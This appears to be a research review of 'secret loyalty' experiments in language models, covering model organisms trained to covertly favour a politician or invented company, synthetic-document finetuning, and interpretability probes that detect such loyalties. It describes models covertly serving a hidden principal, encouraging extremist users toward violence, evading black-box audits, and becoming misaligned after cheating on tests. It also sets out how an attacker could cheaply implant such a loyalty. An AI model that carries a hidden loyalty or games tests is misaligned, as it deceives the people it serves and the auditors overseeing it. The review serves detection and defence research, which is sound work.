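Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, has trained many models on synthetic documents. Its paper *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes a "saliency problem", in which a model often answers direct questions about a taught fact correctly but shows no sign of the fact in its reasoning or actions on a task. In the paper's example, a model that has learned that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming may never think of the regulators when asked to tidy up the code behind a website. The paper suggests this may mainly affect smaller models.

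This would matter more for the pipefitters than for a grader, because a coding task often includes cues that something will check the work, but a request for help with a shipyard's budget doesn't point to a small union. A secretly loyal model would have to make that connection itself. By contrast, the model that Lamerton and Roger trained in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* acted on its loyalty in conversations where the user's own extreme views pointed towards the politician it served.

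Taught beliefs can also fail to influence what a model learns next. Models trained on coding tasks where they can cheat often become broadly misaligned, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. A prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable during this training prevents most of the damage. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could have the same effect if the model learned from them beforehand. They used the documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that cheating on tests helps developers find and fix weaknesses.

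By the usual measures, the model believed this. It described cheating favorably, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. But when the researchers trained it on tasks where it could cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

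The same method worked when the documents created a new association. Jose and Stastny taught another copy that AI models which cheat tend to judge ethical questions by consequences, an association the original model didn't make. After this copy learned to cheat, it judged ethical questions by consequences much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had much effect. They conclude that documents at this scale can add an association but do not easily override an existing one, even when tests suggest that the model believes the documents. The conclusion is tentative because they worked with one model and one set of tasks, and cheating may have unusually strong ties to misbehaviour in pretraining text.

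If it is right, an unknown principal has an advantage over a famous one. Nobody has written about the pipefitters' union, so a new association has nothing to override. If documents link the union's name with secrecy or with the shipyard contract, later training on a few acts of loyalty might bring out the rest of the associated behavior. For a famous union, the documents would have to override associations from decades of newspaper reports.

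The advantage probably doesn't extend to everything about the pipefitters, because the model has strong associations with unions in general. Suppose the officers secretly want to trade lower wages for job security. A trained model might state this correctly and even defend it, yet after further training act as though the union wanted higher pay. Nobody has tested this, but such a model would appear to succeed on every measure of belief that Jose and Stastny used.

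### What a model assumes when nobody tells it

None of these experiments tested what a model assumes when it is given a principal but not told what that principal wants. The model would probably assume that the principal wants what most organisations want, which is more money, a good reputation and protection from rivals. That would be sensible, since pretraining text is full of companies pursuing those things. How far a model would act on that assumption for an unknown name is an open question.

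The nearest evidence comes from an early attempt by Højmark and colleagues, who taught each model the wishes of only one party. They expected the model trained to please the leadership to respond mainly to the leadership's wishes, but it responded about equally to anyone's. After reading that European law favoured comprehensions, for example, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it used them. The researchers call this belief transfer. It may be sensible inference, or the method may have caused the model to attribute one party's newly learned wish to another. To address this, the researchers taught opposite wishes for two parties.

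Belief transfer suggests that a model without information about its principal may go beyond generic interests and borrow specific ones from whichever party it has read about most recently. A model serving the pipefitters could adopt the published demands of a plumbers' union, even if the two disagree. Anyone who didn't know the pipefitters' real position would see this as well-informed loyalty.

### An example with ginger beer

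Imagine a small company called Marrowby that makes ginger beer. It sells only through cafés, which send the empty bottles back for refilling, and its owner wants to keep it that way. Pretraining text contains nothing about Marrowby. A model that somehow became loyal to it might meet the following situations:

| Situation | What generic assumptions suggest | What Marrowby wants |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks what to drink at a picnic | Recommend Marrowby | The same |
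| A café owner compares it with a rival's ginger beer | Favour Marrowby | The same |
| A supermarket buyer asks about stocking it | Encourage the buyer | Discourage the buyer, because the bottles wouldn't come back |
| A council asks for views on a compulsory bottle deposit | Oppose it as an extra cost | Support it, because Marrowby already collects its bottles |
| A designer asks which of two labels to use | Nothing in particular | The plain one, because the owner dislikes cartoons |

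The first two are promoter's work, and the model needs only the name and the knowledge that Marrowby sells drinks to get them right. In the supermarket and deposit cases, a model relying on generic assumptions would work against its principal while trying to help, and in the label case it could only guess. For all three, it would need to be taught the facts or have a way to ask the owner.

A little arithmetic shows when the generic guess fails. For two possible actions a and b, let g be how much more a typical drinks company would value a than b, and let d be the adjustment for Marrowby's own circumstances. Then

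V(a) − V(b) = g + d

where V is the value to Marrowby. A model that knows only g chooses correctly as long as g and g + d have the same sign. In the picnic case, g for recommending Marrowby might be 4 and d might be −1, perhaps because the company can barely meet demand. The total is 3, so the generic choice is still right. For supporting the deposit scheme, g might be −3 and d might be 5. The total is 2, and a model that knows only g opposes a law its principal wants. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest amount of ignorance does no harm until a choice turns on something peculiar to the firm.

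The deposit scheme is a better test than picnic questions, which couldn't reveal whether a model had learned anything about Marrowby beyond its trade, however many were asked. Using the method of opposite wishes, a researcher would take two copies of a model that favours Marrowby, teach one that the company supports the scheme and the other that the company opposes it, and compare their advice to the council. If both copies opposed the scheme, the model would be acting on generic interests or failing to recall what it had learned, and direct questions about Marrowby's position could help to separate those explanations. A third copy, taught only that a rival drinks company supports the scheme, would show whether the model was attributing another company's wishes to Marrowby.

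Marrowby's wishes could also change, for example if a new owner signed a contract with a supermarket. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* asks whether a loyal AI should follow its principal as they were when they created it or as they are now. A model that learned Marrowby's wishes from documents can follow only those wishes until someone tells it that they have changed.

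## Models trained to favour one principal, and whether the loyalty stays with that name

The Marrowby example assumed a model already loyal to the company. Researchers have trained a few models to be loyal, mostly to much better-known principals. They call these models model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study.

The most careful study of this kind is Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, to favour a real politician, called A in the paper. The model was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when this would help A, and to behave like a normal assistant in every other conversation.

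The training conversations included contrasting cases in which the assistant refused. In these, either nobody wanted to do anything extreme for A, or an extremist wanted to help a different politician.

### Three models that kept to one politician

For the tests, Lamerton and Roger had a different language model write the conversations, with new kinds of user and new writing styles. An automated judge read every reply and counted the loyalty as active in a conversation if any reply showed it. The last row of the table is for a 7B model they trained without contrasting cases.

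| Model | Loyalty active when it should be | Inactive when nobody wanted extreme action for A | Inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, no contrasting cases | 77% | 78% | 81% |

The last column shows principal selectivity. Across the three models trained with contrasting cases, the loyalty activated for another politician in one conversation out of 300. Three other 7B models, whose training included far more ordinary conversation, had no such failures in 100 conversations each.

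Model size made no difference to how often the loyalty appeared, although a 32-billion-parameter model presumably contains much more information about A than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The loyalty may therefore depend little on information about A beyond the name, in which case an unknown name might work nearly as well. This is only weak evidence, because A is a prominent politician and even the smallest model's training data probably included a great deal about A.

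The near-perfect selectivity is also less impressive than it looks, because Qwen's safety training had already taught it to refuse extremists. When the model refuses to help an extremist who supports somebody else, it is mostly doing what it did before. A loyal shopping assistant would be a harder test, because it has to recommend something in every conversation.

The politicians in the tests may also have been familiar from training. Lamerton and Roger list new user traits, writing styles and patterns of escalation in the test conversations, but not new politicians, so the models might have learned to refuse for eight particular people rather than for everyone except A. In a separate check, they used four politicians who weren't among those eight. Deliberate attempts to draw out the loyalty worked 18% of the time for A and 4% to 8% for each of the others, so the preference for A probably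 isn't limited to comparisons with those eight.

### What the model learned without contrasting cases

The 7B model trained without contrasting cases tells us more about what a model learns from favouring someone. It had only seen conversations in which the assistant encouraged extremists who supported A. When tested on extremists who supported other politicians, it showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations, distributed very unevenly:

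| Other politician | Active conversations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9 of 17 | 53% | 31–74% |
| B2 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5–70% |
| B3 | 2 of 9 | 22% | 6–55% |
| B4 | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7–43% |
| B5 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 3–56% |
| B6 | 2 of 23 | 9% | 2–27% |
| B7 | 1 of 14 | 7% | 1–31% |
| B8 | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0–26% |

Lamerton and Roger say that the politicians near the top resemble A politically, unlike those near the bottom, and conclude that the model learned a loyalty to politicians like A, not to A specifically. The category hypothesis predicts this result, which also fits the Bayesian argument that examples about A alone can't separate the two explanations.

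The evidence for a category is thin, though, because only B1 clearly stands out. Without B1, the rate is 10 of 83, or 12%, and the intervals for the other seven politicians all overlap. A gap as large as the one between B1 and the rest would seldom arise by chance, but the results fit a loyalty to A and one near-double about as well as they fit a loyalty to a category. The paper keeps the politicians anonymous, so readers can't judge who resembles whom.

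The judge also made mistakes. Lamerton and Roger checked ten flagged conversations about other politicians, most of them from this model, and disagreed with the judge on three. If the same error rate applies to all 19 flagged conversations, about 13 were flagged correctly, but because the check was so small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 17. The pattern also depends on which flags were wrong. In the unlikely extreme case that all six mistaken flags concerned B1, its rate would drop to 3 of 17, or 18%, and the pattern would almost disappear.

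A second result fits poorly with loyalty of any kind. When extremists wanted to act *against* A, the judge flagged 39 of 100 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think the model had learned to respond to extreme content concerning A, whether or not it would help A. A bodyguard who encourages people to attack his employer isn't loyal to the employer, or to people like the employer. This looks more like an association between a name, a tone and a kind of reply. (The printed instructions to the judge also mention replies that help A's opponents as an edge case without ruling on them, so it's hard to be sure what all 39 flags mean.)

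The name affected the failure rate, which was 39% for extreme content aimed against A, 19% for extreme content supporting someone else, and 5% when nobody expressed an extreme view. If the training had only weakened the model's refusals, the rates for the two kinds of extreme conversation should have been about equal. But the selectivity results include no untrained model for comparison, so some of the 19% may be Qwen's ordinary failure rate.

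A model can identify which politicians resemble A because its training data covers all of them. If it had no information about the pipefitters' union except the name, the category might be anything the name suggests, or even every organisation whose name was unfamiliar to the model.

### What the training cost measures

Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor, a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, took about 900 examples to teach, compared with the 60,000 used for this loyalty. The difference might reflect how much more data it takes to make a model loyal to a principal.

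But the fixed reply also names A. Both trainings concern the same politician, so whatever the name costs, both of them paid it. Let n(b, p) be the number of examples needed to teach behaviour b toward principal p. The study compares

n(loyalty, A) with n(fixed reply, A)

and the cost of using an obscure name would be

n(b, unknown name) − n(b, famous name)

with the behaviour b held the same. The first comparison could come out at 60,000 to 900 while the second difference was 50, or 50,000.

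In the backdoor result, at around 1,000 examples, the model also gave the fixed reply to 21% of prompts that didn't contain the phrase. This fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples, so the model learned to give the reply long before it learned to limit it to prompts with the phrase. If loyalties work similarly, an attacker could get a model to favour the pipefitters with fairly little training, then put most of the effort into stopping it from favouring everyone else. That would also help defenders, since an attacker who stopped early would leave a loyalty that showed up in conversations where it wasn't intended.

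### Whether a wider character comes with the name

Training a model to favour someone might also change more than how it treats that person. A model trained to recommend the pipefitters' union could begin to talk like a shop steward and take a union man's view of strikes, taxes and employers. This would help an attacker, because the model would take on some of the union's interests without further training, but auditors could also notice the change. Narrow training has had wider effects before, in an experiment where models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations.

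Lamerton and Roger's models can't show whether the loyalty stays with the principal they were trained to favour. Their replies in ordinary conversations hardly changed, but the training explicitly kept those replies close to the original model's.

The closest direct test used preferences for sports teams. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and asked both to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly they supported issues such as gay marriage, gun rights and immigration.

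The two copies changed in similar ways. Both copies' answers became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, an unexpected combination for either region. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always answered 9. When Terry asked for explanations, some answers were incoherent, such as the coastal copy's explanation of its abortion rating, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

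The change seems to have come from training the model to have favourites, and it made little difference which ones. Terry suggests that the models had learned to express opinions, which the original usually declines to do, or that the training had made them less coherent. A third copy, trained to name teams from all over the country, would have helped to show which explanation was right. For the pipefitters, the result is mild evidence that a model trained to have a preference doesn't automatically acquire the politics of the people who usually hold it. But a list of nearly a hundred teams doesn't describe any particular fan, and many people in the South vote for Democrats.

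Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how a trained character spreads to new topics. They tested a persona that gives unsafe advice and a sycophantic one that flatters the user. For instance, they trained models to give unsafe medical advice and then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about home repairs. Across five models and many variations in training, the two rates followed nearly the same line:

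Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The slope β measures how strongly behaviour on the new topic tracks behaviour on the trained one. Most ordinary changes to training, such as its length, moved models along the line without changing the line much, so models that showed less of the behaviour on the new topic usually showed less of it on the trained topic too.

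Models trained to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on other topics, but the unsafe-advice persona usually carried over less fully. The line also predicted flattery quite well in models left out of the calculation (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect), and unsafe advice less well (0.67).

The study did not test any loyalties. Flattery is closer to loyalty than unsafe advice is, since it consists of pleasing a particular person, but that person is whoever is talking to the model. If loyalty to a third party spread as easily as flattery, a model trained to favour the pipefitters in conversations about building sites might also favour them when writing a budget. That would count against Kwon's doubt that a loyalty trained in one kind of conversation would carry over to unrelated work. If loyalty behaved more like unsafe advice, it would spread less.

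The same equation can be roughly applied to spread between names by replacing the trained topic with A and the new topic with other politicians. Without contrasting cases, Lamerton and Roger's 7B model activated in 77% of conversations for A and 19% for others. With them, it activated in 69.5% for A. If contrasting cases had only weakened the loyalty, moving the model along a line with a slope between 0.6 and 1, the rate for others should have fallen to about 13% to 15%. It fell to 0 of 100. Contrasting cases therefore seem to change where a loyalty applies without weakening it much. This estimate borrows a pattern from a different kind of experiment, and one pair of models can't establish a line, but the difference between the predicted and observed rates is large.

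Training may have no single loyal character to attach. Huang and colleagues, who trained agents to protect whichever party they represented, say loyalty depends on the relationship and the role. An agent has to judge whose interests it represents and who may see which information. They found that protecting information involves several separate skills, and they argue against treating loyalty as one tendency. If so, a model might promote the pipefitters or keep their secrets without doing both.

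### Loyalty to invented companies

At Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), held in July with Formation Research, participants built small loyal models over a weekend. One of them, described in *quillory-r2_data* (bookxd, 2026), is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that favours an invented principal, Quillory, a company selling software for monitoring other software. Quillory's five competitors are also made up, so a model with no preference should recommend each of the six companies about 16.7% of the time.

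The loyal model chose Quillory in 79.7% of 59 test prompts. A control model without the loyalty, described in bookxd's *quillory-c0_matched* (2026), chose it in 17.2%. The control had only about a fifth as much training, but extra training alone is unlikely to have made the model favour one invented company among six. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can attach a promoter's habit to an unknown name. It also shows that the habit need not spread to every unfamiliar name, since the competitors were unfamiliar too.

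The model was less good at learning *when* to favour Quillory. The team wanted it to do so only for users in regulated industries, such as banking and aviation. Instead, it learned to favour Quillory by default, and less often for users in unregulated industries. Mentioning a regulated industry made almost no difference. Mentioning an unregulated one, such as landscape gardening, lowered the rate by 37 points, to about 42%, which was still far above chance.

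These numbers vary between training runs. In bookxd's *quillory-r2_rep* (2026), a related model trained on fewer conversations chose Quillory 59.3% of the time, and mentioning a regulated industry raised the rate by 17 points. In a model with no loyalty, adding a clause about a feature that one company advertised could raise that company's share by up to 41.5 points. A prompt that happened to suit Quillory could easily make a model look loyal, so the team compared prompts that differed in only one detail.

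None of Quillory's competitors was famous, an advantage that a real unknown company wouldn't have. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three ordinary models by asking them to recommend one of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real, and the other nine were fictional, with names that the models didn't recognise and that turned up nothing in web searches. The models never recommended a fictional brand. To promote an unknown company in a real market, training would have to overcome this preference for the famous competitor, and the Quillory experiment didn't test whether it could.

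A model can also recommend a company without caring about its interests. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane tried to measure the difference in two small models trained to favour fictional principals. The method measures how strongly a model favours the principal across a series of decisions, and separates a constant preference from one that grows with the stakes. Only the second kind shows that the model treats the principal's interests as a reason to act, rather than just liking the principal. Compared with controls whose training differed by only about 120 tokens of answers, the loyal models showed the constant preference but not the one that grows with the stakes.

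Wu and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Models responded much more consistently to the label "sponsored" than to the size of the commission. Both results look like the promoter character, not the retainer. However, the LoyalLens models had fewer than two billion parameters, and a larger model might have learned more from the same examples.

### Famous and unknown names side by side

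Most of the other small models have real principals. xero91, in *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, trained ten of them to slant answers on a narrow topic toward countries, companies, political movements, a politician or the head of an AI company. Only the principal and the topic changed between models, so the project comes close to attaching one behaviour to ten different names. The loyalty activated in 50% to 100% of the cases where it should have, and principal selectivity was 100% for all ten.

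Those perfect scores should be treated with caution. The activation rates all look like fractions of twelve, which suggests about a dozen test cases per model. If the selectivity tests were that small, a model whose loyalty activated for one in five other principals could still have scored perfectly. xero91 doesn't identify the principals, so readers can't check whether scores were lower for the less familiar ones.

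ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* includes models that favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi and others that favour the reverse. Reversing the loyalty is a good control because a general fondness for soft drinks would benefit both brands equally. The project also includes a model that rates *Shrek* the greatest film ever made, which is a belief rather than a loyalty. But the description gives no test results, and both brands are among the most famous in the world, so the models can't show what happens with an unfamiliar one.

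None of these experiments trained the same loyalty toward both a famous name and an unknown one. Lamerton and Roger used well-known politicians, the Quillory team used only invented companies, and the behaviours they trained have little in common. None of the experiments varied the archetype either, for example by training one copy of a model as a promoter and another as a retainer for the same principal. The research agenda that Forethought summarises proposes building loyal models that differ in two ways: when they act and how freely they choose their actions. It doesn't propose varying how well known the principal is, so researchers could follow it thoroughly without testing an obscure name.

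A fairly small experiment could cover both gaps. Researchers could train four copies of a model, two of them to serve Coca-Cola and two to serve an invented cola company, with one promoter and one retainer for each. The promoter would recommend the drink, and the retainer would also have to act on less obvious interests described in documents, as in the Marrowby example. For each role, they would measure how many more examples the invented company needed:

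extra cost = n(role, invented company) − n(role, Coca-Cola)

If the unknown company needed almost no extra training in either role, the open-slot hypothesis would look much stronger. If it needed little extra training for the promoter but a lot for the retainer, the name itself would be easy to attach, and most of the extra training would go into teaching the model what the company wants and how to act on it. A lot of extra training for both roles would favour the whole-character hypothesis, at least for companies, although the promoter would also have to overcome the head start that *Incumbent Advantage* found for famous brands. If the researchers compared each cola only with invented competitors, as the Quillory team did, the unknown company would no longer face famous rivals, but Coca-Cola would keep its head start, so they would also need to measure each model's preferences before training.

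## What measurements inside models show about names and loyalty

The four cola models would show how much training each loyalty needs, but models can behave alike for different internal reasons. To find out whether a loyal pattern has an open place for a name, researchers have to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. At a given layer and token, the activations form a long list of numbers, x. A direction is a weighting of those numbers that tracks some property, such as whether a name is familiar. A probe measures how far the activations point in a direction:

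score = w · x + b

Here w is the direction and b is a constant. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations (called steering) and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

If the open-slot hypothesis is right, loyalty to the pipefitters and loyalty to Coca-Cola should have a common part inside the model. Roughly, training a model to serve principal N would change its activations by

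d(N) = ℓ + n(N)

where ℓ represents serving somebody and n(N) represents who that is. A probe that detects ℓ in one loyal model should then detect it in the other, and replacing n(pipefitters) with n(Coca-Cola) should make the model serve the company instead. If the whole-character hypothesis is right, ℓ should be small or missing. The category hypothesis predicts that loyalties to two unions have more in common than loyalties to a union and a drinks company.

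### How a model links names within a prompt

Researchers have made swaps of this kind for simpler links. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. Their evidence supports this account of how a large enough model answers:

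1. The model adds a vector to the activations for "Alice" that works like a tag, and adds a matching tag to "France".
2. It gives "Bob" and "Thailand" a different pair of matching tags.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.
4. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

The tag doesn't depend on which name or country it marks. The activations for a name e in the k-th pair are approximately

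f(e) + b(k)

where f(e) represents the name and b(k) is the tag. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on the two countries in a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now behaved as though Alice lived in Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

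The tags also work across tasks. In passages with three people, where guessing would give about 33%, the model scored 88% with tags estimated from other passages about countries and 71% with tags from questions about coloured shapes. It scored only 47% with tags from short biographies, a task with longer answers.

This is quite close to an open slot, since the same tags can link many names to many attributes. Such tags may be part of how a one-line prompt made models favour the invented company Ramp AI, though Feng and Steinhardt studied where people live, not whom they serve. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes related research on Llama-3-70B. The model tracks what characters in a story believe by linking each character to an object and its state, then following the link back when a question requires it. Tracking beliefs is somewhat closer to tracking a master's wishes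 than tracking where people live is.

Later work complicates this account. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 linked groups, such as Ann with ale, Joe with jam and Pete with pie. They found that models combine three ways of looking up an answer, using position ("whatever goes with the second person"), the name itself ("whatever goes with Ann"), or a pointer straight to the answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls looking up by name perhaps the most intuitive mechanism, but models can't always use it. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activations for "Tim" can't contain information about the drink, and the model needs another method to answer who loves tea.

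The positional mechanism works well at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it accounts for only about 20% of a model's behaviour, and its errors tend to point to neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the other two mechanisms compensate for much of this. An assistant with twenty clients in its prompt might still occasionally attribute one client's wishes to the next client on the list. That risk could be greater for unfamiliar names if the model finds them harder to look up, but the examples here use ordinary first names and foods, so they don't test this.

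All these mechanisms work only when both halves of the link are in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish such links from facts that a model recalls from its weights. Suppose training has made a model loyal to the pipefitters' union, and a user asks for help with a shipyard's budget. The prompt mentions neither the union nor anyone's duty to serve it, so the model has nothing to tag. Training must have stored the link in the weights, where a link can work in one direction and fail in the other, as the experiments on reversed facts showed.

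Written reasoning could put the link back into the text, where the model can use the same mechanism it uses for Alice and Bob. This may be part of why models combine newly learned facts much better when they can reason in writing.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

When a prompt contains a name but no information about it, the model has to recall any facts about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that models represent whether they recognise the name. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

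Across all four types, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known feature, while an invented player called Wilson Brown and the song "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown one. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown feature in the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every question in a set of 100. They could also make it decline a question about a famous player. When they removed the model's ability to represent this feature's direction, it refused much less often.

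The unknown feature also affected recall. Some attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carry facts from the name to where the model will write its answer. These heads attended less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown feature reduced their attention even to famous ones. This steering was very strong, however, at roughly twice the size of the activations it changed, and it had less effect in larger models.

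*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model plays the Assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default. The researchers asked it which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and it declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for a known answer suppressed the default features, and the model answered basketball. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Without the Assistant format, as a plain text predictor, its answer for Batkin was pickleball.

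Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism they found is only part of the explanation. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity.

An unknown-name signal should affect a loyalty most when the model has to recall what its principal wants. In the ginger beer example, a model asked about a bottle deposit scheme would have to retrieve Marrowby's position, and the relevant attention heads would be less likely to do so if the name were unfamiliar. The model might also say it had no information about Marrowby, which would be out of character for a devoted servant. A promoter's habit doesn't depend on such facts, so the signal should affect it much less. The model trained to favour Quillory fits this prediction, though its training may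 have made the name familiar.

Recognising a name could also lead a model to give false information about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of its known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name, and they helped suppress its default of not answering. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the team. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude can make this kind of error when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

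Training documents could leave Marrowby in the same situation as Karpathy. If every document named the company but only a few gave its views on bottles, the model might recognise Marrowby, stop treating its position as unknown, and assume it held the usual views of a drinks company. The model would then confidently oppose the deposit scheme that Marrowby supports. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives another example of recognition without accuracy. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity-recognition features still worked on this wrong answer.

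### One vector added everywhere

Some of what looks like a learned link to a name could be a more general change in the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated several earlier experiments on Gemma 3 12B, including those with code names for cities and functions. In another task, they trained the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk.

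The researchers trained a small addition to one layer of the model. In the tasks they compared, it added nearly the same direction at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they extracted this direction and added it alone, they got some of the same behaviour. For the model trained to avoid risk, the direction was closest to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages, and also to "clarinet", for reasons that are unclear.

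A constant vector changes the activations by the same amount whatever the text is about:

x′ = x + v

A link to a name needs something more:

x′ = x + g(x) × v

where g(x) is 1 when the text concerns the pipefitters and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a model rates both the pipefitters and a rival plumbers' union at 5 out of 10, and v directly adds 2 points to the rating. The constant vector raises both unions to 7, so the pipefitters gain no advantage. With the name-dependent version, the pipefitters go up to 7 and the plumbers stay at 5.

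For codenamed cities and functions, Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly, but added them only at the tokens of the code name. They had therefore already set g(x), and training only had to find a v that gave the name its meaning. When they compared directions in the ordinary training, their similarity measure ignored length and sign, so the trained layer could have added a lot at the code name and very little elsewhere. Based on their results, a constant vector explains a general disposition like caution well, but explains loyalty to a particular name much less completely.

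A constant vector can still have effects that depend on the text, because later layers don't simply add up their inputs. Wang and colleagues trained one to make a model choose risky options only when a signal was present. They added the same vector whether or not the signal appeared, and the model still behaved almost perfectly on new examples like those in its training. They suggest, with preliminary evidence, that the vector changed what later layers attended to, so it affected the model's choices only when the signal was present. A vector could conceivably make a model respond to mentions of a union in the same way. But the model did badly when they tested whether it could report having such a trigger, and so did a model with more ordinary training.

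Another limit is that the single-vector explanation for the tasks on cities and functions comes from a simplified form of training, because the version trained in every layer almost completely failed those tests.

Wang and colleagues propose that training works by steering a model toward something it already represents. A model probably already represents serving a master, so a vector pointing toward ℓ might be easy to find. But it has no representation of an unknown principal such as the pipefitters' union, so n(N) would have to come from whatever it represents about trade unions and Birmingham, or from further training.

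### Characters reused from pretraining

The evidence that models reuse parts of characters is stronger than the evidence that they reuse loyalty in particular. *The persona selection model* gives several examples. Researchers identified features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in pretraining text show those traits. Strengthening the features made the Assistant show the traits too. In versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after narrow training, the feature that most strongly controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

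Researchers found directions inside a model for traits including evil and sycophancy, and the model moved along the same directions whether a prompt or training had produced the trait. If loyalty works like this, the experiments that used prompts may be more informative about trained loyalties than their critics allow, at least concerning ℓ. They would still provide little evidence about how a model stores the name.

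Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect: researchers could be finding mainly the representations that a model reuses from pretraining, because these may be easier to interpret than ones it builds from scratch. A loyalty to an obscure principal might depend partly on new representations that current tools miss.

Loyalty also differs from traits like sarcasm and evil because it requires someone to be loyal to. The reuse of character traits therefore makes it more plausible that a general pattern of service exists, but it doesn't show that the pattern can be attached to a new company or person.

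A model can fill in a lot from a role. For example, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When told it was a graduate student, it answered correctly. The preschool prompt hadn't mentioned an age or used the word "child", but the model activated features for young children and for playing a child, and these strengthened its features for not knowing. Strengthening just one of the features made the model say it was five years old.

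Anthropic presents this as an informal look at one prompt. If the same happens with "you are the family's loyal butler", the model would fill in discretion and good manners from what it has learned about butlers, but it would not fill in what this particular family wants.

### Whether one principal's direction detects another's

The LoyalLens project bears more directly on whether loyalties have a common part. In it, 2vane trained a probe to distinguish the activations of a small loyal model from those of a matched control on identical prompts. 2vane scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen loyal example above a randomly chosen control example. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

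The probe scored 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the fictional principal, and the result held in a second model family. But a direction that detected loyalty to one principal didn't transfer to another, and 2vane claims only to detect each loyalty separately.

A perfect score on unrelated prompts suggests that the training changed the model's activations on almost any prompt, somewhat as adding a constant vector would. 2vane argues that only loyalty could explain the difference between the loyal model and its control, because their training was almost identical. This strong control makes the few answers that differed the likely cause, but the probe may have detected a trace of learning those particular answers rather than a representation of serving anyone.

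Perfect scores can also mislead when test examples closely resemble training examples. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* raises this possibility after a collusion probe fell to an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60 and no layer reliably encoded a signal that held across scenarios. 2vane's tools reduce this risk by keeping related examples together when splitting the data.

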